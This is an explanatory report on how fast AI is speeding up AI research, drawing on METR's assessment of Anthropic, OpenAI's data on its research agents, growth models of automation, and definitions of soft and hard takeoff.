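The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 assessing how much AI was speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work required the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

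METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The confidence interval covers only statistical error in one analysis, whereas this wider range also reflects doubts about what the scores mean.

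The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR knew as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic had earlier calculated an acceleration of 1.7 in its documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and the newest models raised it to 1.9. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend.

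METR was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's compute was already growing every year before October 2025. Steady growth in compute should make a steady contribution to the index, so compute could explain the change only if its growth had sped up. METR had the company's internal compute figures and ruled this out.

Better ideas, better data and more staff remain possible causes. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

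The 80% is much less certain than the 1.9. The ECI sped up by nearly as much in 2024, when AI was too weak to be the main cause, so we can't tell the cause from the size of the change. METR relied partly on interviews and surveys, which were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. Staff said AI mostly assisted human researchers and rarely contributed entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

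### Reasons to doubt the estimate

The result depends on how one draws the trend. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration for AI to explain.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also warned that Anthropic's scores may have grown unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. That would raise the acceleration, which is the current growth rate divided by the earlier one. If the index now rises by 29 points a year, an earlier rate of 15 gives an acceleration of 1.9, but an earlier rate of 20 would give only 1.45.

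A single large advance could also look like a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong had Claude refit the trend in METR's chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted quite well, but a jump alone did not fit. These were quick refits to a handful of points, not a formal test. They leave open how much of the past year's gain came from one new, stronger model family and would not recur each year.

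AECI measures work that is easy to check, so it may exaggerate gains in general usefulness. It may also miss gains in research ability. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reports that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher on AECI than the comparison model, but on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. METR therefore thought the true acceleration could be higher or lower than its estimate, and noted that some growth rates had recently risen further.

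Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic made extensive use of its right to remove non-public information. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

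In one of these hidden analyses, METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would significantly hold back progress over the following 12 months. If experiments aren't limiting research, extra AI researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips better than the pessimistic models assume. But METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in its final view. Companies also keep buying chips, so the absence of a bottleneck over one year doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

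### Anthropic's own estimates and its reply

Anthropic's public estimates had been lower than METR's. In April 2026 the company wrote that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress, and that the gains came mostly from carrying out engineering work, not from better research judgement. In August it still believed the speed-up was less than twofold, but Benzinga (2026) reports that it had become less sure because its models were nearing the top scores on its most concrete tests.

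A private version of the August report was more equivocal. Its central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded in a separate review that the public version understated how much progress was accelerating.

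Part of the difference comes from what the two organisations compare. Anthropic's threshold is research moving twice as fast as it would without any AI. METR's 1.9 is the speed of progress now relative to before October 2025, when AI already helped a little, and it includes causes other than AI. If AI sped up research by a factor of 1.1 in the earlier period and by a further factor of 1.7 since then, the total speed-up compared with having no AI would be about 1.9. Whether the company meets Anthropic's threshold therefore depends on small assumptions like these.

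Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to METR on the day it published its assessment. He agreed with many of the conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

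### How much research OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI has published more about individual tasks. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that people still had to steer these agents, and that over the previous six months a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long.

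According to the company's November report, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Success varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two from a Russian press report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

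| Work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

In broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The weaker categories limit how far the stronger ones can speed up a whole project.

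These success rates also depend on which tasks researchers give to agents, as well as on the agents' ability, and OpenAI warned that researchers' choices may have changed. Success rates could rise with the same model if researchers have learned to delegate tasks that suit agents, but the figures understate the improvement if researchers have started to delegate more ambitious work. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which could exclude some of the messiest work.

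Critics of benchmark forecasts find support in the same data. Naam calculates that between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizon had predicted. But success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

People still supplied most of the main ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes what researchers told OpenAI about its latest models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pre-training staff (who work on the first and largest stage of training) credited every core idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pre-training staff developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but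 worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

This is only what the staff recalled, and people may be reluctant to credit a tool with their best ideas. But it fits OpenAI's usage data, in which high-level planning was a very small part of what agents wrote. AI was doing more of the work needed to test an idea, but people still mostly decided what to try.

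OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, the first answer implies that agents make the remaining staff about 1.7 times as productive. But the last people added to a team usually contribute less than the first, so the implied speed-up is probably smaller. The question is hypothetical, but staff may answer more carefully when asked about a concrete trade than when asked how many times faster they work.

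### Comparing progress on the indices

The Russian report says frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since September 2024 for reasoning models, up from 6 for models without reasoning. In the next table, the second Anthropic figure is dprkay's reading of the slope on METR's chart, and the first is that slope divided by 1.9.

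| Series | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, best reasoning models | since September 2024 | 14 |
| OpenAI's internal version, frontier models | since August 2025 | 16.4 |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | before October 2025 | about 15 |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | since October 2025 | about 29 |

The companies maintain their own versions of these indices, so a point may not be worth exactly the same on each. OpenAI's trend is 17% steeper than Epoch AI's, but the two cover different periods, so the 17% doesn't measure an acceleration. Still, OpenAI's figure shows nothing like the doubling at Anthropic. AI could be helping Anthropic much more, or its unreleased models could account for the difference. AECI could also exaggerate the acceleration, which would fit METR's lower estimate of 1.4. The published data don't distinguish between these explanations.

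### Code, self-reports and work "led" by AI

Other company figures are much larger than a factor of two, but they don't directly measure the speed of research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as before coding agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

Kwa worked out what eight times as much code would imply if the code were as good as before. Suppose researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding (a different β from the difficulty parameter), code output rises by a factor M, and AI gives no help with anything else. In the simplest economic model, their total output rises by

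U = M^β

Because coding is only half the job (β = 1/2), an eightfold rise in code (M = 8) makes researchers about 2.8 times as productive (U = √8).

U barely depends on whether code and other work are complements or substitutes, staying between about 2.75 and 2.9 across a wide range of cases. When they are strong complements, researchers soon need more ideas and analysis rather than more code, so they spend less time coding. Code output can then rise eightfold only if AI makes each hour of coding far more than eight times as productive, which frees a lot of time for other work. When code and other work are close substitutes, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a smaller gain per hour is enough for the same eightfold rise. If AI helps more with low-stakes code than with important code, U falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

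But AI-written code may not be equivalent to the old code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate of U to about 2. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. Such code may be useful, but less so than the code people wrote when every line took effort.

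Counting code can also understate the gain, because AI helps with reading, analysis and writing too. If AI made all the other work 1.3 times as productive, U would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone is about 2.5. He stresses that this is his opinion and some of his colleagues disagree.

Self-reported gains are higher still. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview raised output fourfold, according to The Decoder. By October, employees with access to the strongest internal model put their gain at about 12 times in informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

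According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that the company would be equally well off without any AI if every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Someone who has just finished a four-hour task in one hour may report a fourfold gain without considering the rest of the week. In a review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) also criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions.

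In September 2026, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. The figure is a share of activity, so it doesn't measure what share of discoveries came from AI or how much faster research went. If the AI-led work took no human time and the mix of work stayed the same, people could complete 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work in the same time.

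That share understates AI's effect in that it leaves out AI's help with work that people lead, which Anthropic's staff described to METR as the main source of the speed-up. But it can also overstate the effect, because agents may lead many cheap, low-value projects that nobody would otherwise have started. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the first quarter of the work was, and OpenAI's results by type of task give some reason to doubt that.

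### From faster researchers to faster progress

When researchers become more productive, AI progress as a whole speeds up by less. Todd, for example, expected a 1.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity to make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* gives two reasons for such a gap, besides the need for compute. Engineering is only part of research labour, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more data.

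Kwa uses a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt for converting between the two:

speed-up of AI research = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

The table applies it with no extra compute, so that the result isolates AI's effect on labour.

| Estimate of researchers' speed-up | Factor | Speed-up of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Eight times as much code, taken at face value | 2.8 | 1.8 |
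| Anthropic survey, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 | 3.9 |

The Slack polls imply a speed-up larger than the threefold acceleration that METR would not have been surprised to find. Kwa's estimate gives 1.7, which happens to match METR's 1.9 if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. The two estimates use different evidence (code output and benchmark scores), but the match is less impressive than it looks because Kwa's figure covers the spring of 2026, before Anthropic had trained Models 2 to 4. Kwa's result also depends on the exponent on labour. If it were 0.4 instead of 0.55, his 2.5 would give a speed-up of only 1.4.

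## Whether faster AI research speeds up science and the economy

The rest of technology doesn't automatically speed up when one company doubles the pace of its AI research. Medicines still need trials, and most of what people buy involves little AI. Forecasts of the effect on the economy differ enormously. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, with forecasters who think world output could grow by more than 30% a year. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how far plentiful AI work can make up for whatever stays scarce.

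### When automation keeps growth steady and when growth explodes

Much of this work builds on Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, who treat AI as the latest stage of a process at least 200 years old, in which machines take over tasks from people. They begin with a simple model by the economist Joseph Zeira:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Here Y is output, K is machines and other capital, L is labour and a is the share of tasks that machines do. If technology, A, grows at rate g, output per worker grows at g/(1−a), because extra output pays for extra machines, which raise output again. If g is 1.2% a year, output per worker grows by 1.8% a year when machines do a third of the tasks and by 2.4% when they do half.

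This doesn't fit the twentieth century, when machines took over many tasks but US growth and capital's share of income stayed roughly constant. Aghion, Jones and Jones explain this stability with Baumol's cost disease. Farming became so productive that food got cheap, so people now spend most of their money on things that are harder to improve, and growth depends mainly on those. This happens when tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1.

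Automation can then produce steady growth. If machines take over the same fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, a fixed workforce concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, and output rises by a constant percentage. In one simulation, growth settles at about 2% a year, and workers still earn around two thirds of all income even though the share of tasks they do shrinks towards zero.

The same reasoning applies to research. Let n be the growth rate of the number of researchers, θ the fraction of the remaining research tasks that AI takes over each year, and σ the elasticity between tasks. With λ = 1, long-run technological growth is

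g = (n + θ/(1−σ)) / β

Without automation, technology grows at a rate of n/β, where n is the growth rate of research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With n at 4.3% and β at 3, that is about 1.4% a year. If AI took over 2% of the remaining research tasks each year, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were 0.5, growth would still be exponential but would double to about 2.8% a year. A single round of automation would raise the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

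Growth can explode once AI does all the research, because a richer economy can build more AI researchers. In the model, this happens if β is below 1. Estimates of β are 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the whole US economy. If machines also do every task in production, growth accelerates for as long as technology keeps improving, because machines can produce more machines without extra workers.

Complete automation isn't necessary if the elasticity is exactly 1. In a simplified form of their condition, with b as the share of research tasks that machines do, growth explodes if

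b > β × (1−a)

With β at 1 and half of production automated, AI would have to do more than half of the research. With β at 3, machines could do 80% of production and AI would still have to do more than 60% of the research. (The economist Phil Trammell found a mistake in the original proof and supplied a correct one. Jones's annotated copy of the chapter also links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.)

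Aghion, Jones and Jones give several reasons why even full automation might disappoint. AI may be better at finding ideas, but it doesn't increase the number there are to find, so good ideas could still run out. Physical limits could also hold back growth. Computers have become about 100 billion times as fast since the Second World War, while power plants, which are subject to the laws of thermodynamics, have improved only modestly. Economic growth did not accelerate with computing speed. An extremely capable AI might find ways round most physical limits, in which case its progress could spread to everything else. Otherwise, the economy will grow at the pace of whatever is essential and hardest to improve.

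Automation also changes what researchers and companies choose to do. If AI makes inventions follow one another almost instantly, each new product becomes obsolete before its inventor can profit from it. Companies then have little reason to pay for research that still needs people. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models invention as the combination of existing ideas and finds that AI can lead firms to combine ideas that are closer together. At first, the increase in research makes up for this, but in one simulation further automation eventually slows the growth of knowledge. This slowdown is a possible side effect, and it depends on the formulas chosen for the simulation.

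### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on these bottlenecks. They call the tasks that hold back production "weak links" and set σ at 0.3. Suppose AI became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | Share of the economy | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
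|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything software now does | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | one third | 19% | 50% | 238% |

If σ were 1, every gain in the table would be infinite. With σ at 0.3, unlimited output on 95% of tasks would make the economy only about 3.6 times as large.

The table leaves out any effect on invention, so Jones and Tonetti also built a model in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. To calibrate it, they estimated how automation had contributed to past growth. By their estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in the US private sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and they improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Had machines taken over no more tasks after 1950, the US would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

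They then ran the model forward from 2020 with two sets of assumptions.

| | AI continues the historical pattern | All machines improve as fast as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement compared with people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated per year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
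| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Infinite income | not in the main case | before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

If the historical pattern continues, incomes in 2060 would be only 13% higher than with constant growth. Whether machines will eventually be able to do every task makes no visible difference for the next 75 years. The long-run growth rate in the main case is 19% a year, but the economy takes so long to approach it that nobody now alive would notice much of the change.

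*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of a weak link in research. Computers can invert a matrix extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth will speed up substantially only after AI has taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

The calibration is less solid than the theory. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines did in each year, a step they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They also describe the paper as preliminary. Past machines each did a few kinds of task, so the historical rate of 1.7% a year may be a poor guide to AI that can learn many kinds of work at once.

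### Research sectors that feed each other

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that much less automation could be enough. They model the economy as a network of research sectors in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. For instance, better AI software helps people design chips, and better chips let companies run more AI systems that do research. In a second feedback loop, higher output pays for more research and computing hardware, which raise output further.

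Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same economists explain more simply that the economy passes this threshold if each dollar spent on running AI eventually produces more than a dollar of output. Checking the condition requires knowing labour's share of income, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each sector, and what share of each sector's tasks AI does.

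If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, 8% would double the long-run growth rate and 13% would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far towards the threshold for explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because chip research has been slowed less by ideas getting harder to find. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors makes output infinite within six years.

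Small amounts of automation have large effects here because growth is very sensitive to them near the threshold. A formula from Jones and Tonetti shows the same pattern. Long-run growth in income per person is Φn/(1−Φ), where Φ is the strength of the whole loop and n is population growth. With n at 1%, a Φ of 0.5 gives growth of 1% a year, 0.67 gives 2% and 0.9 gives 9%. When Φ reaches 1, the formula no longer applies and growth becomes explosive.

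The 13% and six-year figures both depend on the assumption that the elasticity is exactly 1, which means that tasks only people can do never become a serious bottleneck. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the past. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, machines have taken over more than 70% of the tasks that people still did in 1950, but growth has not exploded.

Davidson and his co-authors agree that bottlenecks matter. With an elasticity below 1, a growing supply of AI labour becomes less and less useful until AI can do more kinds of task. But they show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Even then, an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach very high growth rates.

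In both models, the outcome depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. At OpenAI, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents could not complete alone fell by 30% between March and October 2026, compared with Jones and Tonetti's historical rate of 1.7% a year. These were digital tasks that researchers chose to give to agents at a company built around AI, so the rate for the whole economy must be far lower. But it would have to be extremely low to match the historical pattern for long.

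### Mathematics

Mathematics is an example of research that needs no laboratory and whose results a computer can check. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and, in October 2026, published 722 manuscripts with 372 groups of results, or roughly one group for every 11 problems. In nearly every case, a single agent worked from a single prompt, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

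Some of the problems were famous. The model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately, and OpenAI also released the proof in a form a computer can check, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI presented a solution to the free group factor problem, which dates from the 1940s, in other manuscripts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* also reports a solution to the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a question in geometry.

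OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier set of results, put the computing cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, while the Navier–Stokes solution reportedly cost millions. OpenAI did not publish the computing time for each of the 4,000 problems, so outsiders can't work out how fast the cost rises as problems get harder. That rate would directly measure how much further this kind of progress can go on a given budget.

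Checking results has become the slow part. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company released about half of the results without full verification. Many of the others have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* points out that experts still have to judge the assumptions and importance of a proof that Lean has accepted, and understand it well enough to build on it. If a specialist needed two weeks for each manuscript, reading all 722 would take about 28 years of work.

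People can still put a good result to use very quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Quanta Magazine reported that mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems within days, and substantially improved the result itself within weeks.

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) argues that such advances could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. This will happen only where mathematics was the obstacle. A faster algorithm can go straight into a computer program, and OpenAI's October release included some improvements to important algorithms. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture mostly shows that certain shortcuts don't exist, which saves researchers from looking for them but doesn't make any existing program faster. So hundreds of solved problems could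 have a small effect on technology, or one of them could have a large effect many years from now.

### Proteins and medicines

In biology, AI can produce candidates much faster than people can test them. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, which had usually required specialised biology models. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five target molecules. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

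A hit rate of one in nine is useful, because a laboratory can test dozens of designs at once. But to become a medicine, a protein has to do more than bind. It also has to reach the right part of the body, work there and do no serious harm. If a new drug takes 12 years to develop and design takes two of those years, AI that made design instantaneous would make development only 1.2 times as fast.

AI could help more by choosing better drug candidates. If better predictions raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if each trial took just as long. A single round of binding tests can't show whether AI improves a drug's odds in trials, and the trials themselves take years.

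Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far better than people at every kind of thinking might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time. They add that these delays may slow harmful uses less than beneficial ones. For example, AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer the vaccine.

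### Programmers' output

Software has none of these physical delays, and programmers adopted AI early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of merged code changes per developer doubled, and the firm did not later reverse a larger share of them. This is good evidence that the extra code worked, but weaker evidence that the firm produced twice as much value, because developers who have to double a count can split their work into smaller changes or take on less important jobs.

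A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked AI's effect on coding, software releases and downloads. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). If the two figures describe the same developers, 2.8 times as much coding produced 1.3 times as many releases. Each doubling of coding would then produce roughly 19% more releases.

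Weak links would produce this pattern. People still have to decide what to build, review the code, test the product and find users, and users have limited time for new programs. But releases and downloads are incomplete measures. They count large and trivial improvements equally, and they leave out software that companies write for their own use, which may be where AI helps most. The gap between coding and releases could also narrow as AI gets better at review and testing.

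### National productivity statistics

Annual US productivity figures show no acceleration yet. TFP grew 0.8% in 2025, slightly below the average since 1950, which is a little over 1% a year in Jones and Tonetti's figures. AI systems were much weaker for most of 2025 than by late 2026, so this growth rate is little evidence about the effect of the newest models. But by 2025, several years of very fast progress in AI had not produced a visible surge in the rest of the economy.

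A small acceleration would be hard to see. Suppose random events move TFP growth up or down by about 1.5 percentage points in a typical year. To be reasonably confident of an increase (at two standard errors), economists would need about two years of data if growth had risen by two points and nine years if it had risen by one. Jones and Tonetti cite two estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the coming decade: less than 0.1 points from Acemoglu, and 0.7 from Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices. Even an increase of 0.7 points would take about 18 years to detect. A few years of data can therefore provide evidence against forecasts of explosive growth, but can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

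TFP is a better measure than GDP of whether AI is raising productivity. When companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, GDP rises because construction and equipment count as output, even if using AI hasn't yet made anyone more productive. TFP adjusts for the extra capital, but it can still miss benefits that have no price, such as free advice from a chatbot, and it reflects a new medicine only once people are buying it.

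### How quickly people and companies adopt AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that the delay between invention and use will last. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that better AI methods affect the economy only after companies have turned them into products, people have learned to use them and organisations have changed how they work, with each step moving at its own pace. Factory owners gained little at first from simply replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt factories around the new source of power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still in areas such as medicine, where mistakes can cause serious harm.

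If they are right, faster research inside AI companies won't change much outside them for a long time. A hospital that needs five years to approve and introduce a new system won't do it in six months just because the system improved faster.

One reply is that AI, unlike electricity, can do some of the work of adoption itself. An agent can connect a new tool to a company's old databases, rewrite outdated software and teach employees how to use it. People can also use AI over the internet on computers they already own, so most offices don't need the equivalent of a new factory. Aghion, Jones and Jones suggest that AI could learn to copy the best existing technologies almost instantly, which would help lagging companies catch up. They add that inventors might then keep their methods secret instead of patenting them, and that poorer countries might not be able to afford the AI that does the copying.

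This reply is strongest for office work and weakest where adoption requires permission, trust or construction. AI can write a hospital's software in a day, but people still have to decide who is liable when the software makes a mistake. The evidence on programmers also supports some caution. They faced few such obstacles, yet a large increase in coding led to a much smaller increase in releases.

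Slow adoption would also weaken the acceleration of AI progress itself. In the model by Davidson and his co-authors, higher output pays for more chips and research, so this feedback loop works only if customers find AI worth paying for. Investors can fund AI companies ahead of their revenue for a few years, but not indefinitely. In the meantime, AI could improve much faster than organisations adopt it. Economic growth might then speed up years later, as organisations adopted existing systems, even if AI research had already slowed.

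## What soft and hard takeoff mean

Since AI can improve much faster than organisations adopt it, people can mean very different things by an AI "takeoff". The term generally refers to the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A soft takeoff is gradual and a hard takeoff is abrupt. The online forum LessWrong describes a soft takeoff as lasting years or decades, and a hard one as a local jump in capability within minutes, days or months. This definition combines how long the transition takes, how abrupt it is and how many projects take part. Other definitions use only one of these criteria, or use economic growth instead.

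### Time on the clock

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies takeoffs by the time from human-level AI to AI vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the book defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom chose these lengths with human reactions in mind. Over decades, governments can respond and developers can test slightly stronger systems one after another, but a takeoff lasting days leaves no time for either.

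It is hard to say when this transition starts, because AI overtakes people at different tasks at different times and so may never be "human-level" in general. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* therefore measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that companies could profitably reorganise the work within a year. There must also be enough chips to run the AI. An AI that could do half of all tasks couldn't automate half of the work if there were only enough chips to run one copy.

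Davidson predicted that going from 20% to 100% would take about three years and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. This takeoff lasts about four years if measured from 20%, but at most one if measured from human-level AI. Some people date the start even earlier. Transformer quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as writing that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening", although people still supervise that research.

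The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses more specific milestones, such as AI that can take over AI research and AI that can do all white-collar work. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), writes that recursive self-improvement won't start at an exact moment. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a sharp acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less, as MK's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026) reports. Their definition doesn't need a human-level starting point, but it requires an estimate of how fast AI would otherwise have improved.

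### The growth of world output

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed by economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. A takeoff that breaks this rule is fast.

If output doubles in T years, its yearly growth rate is 2^(1/T) − 1.

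| Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 3.5% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
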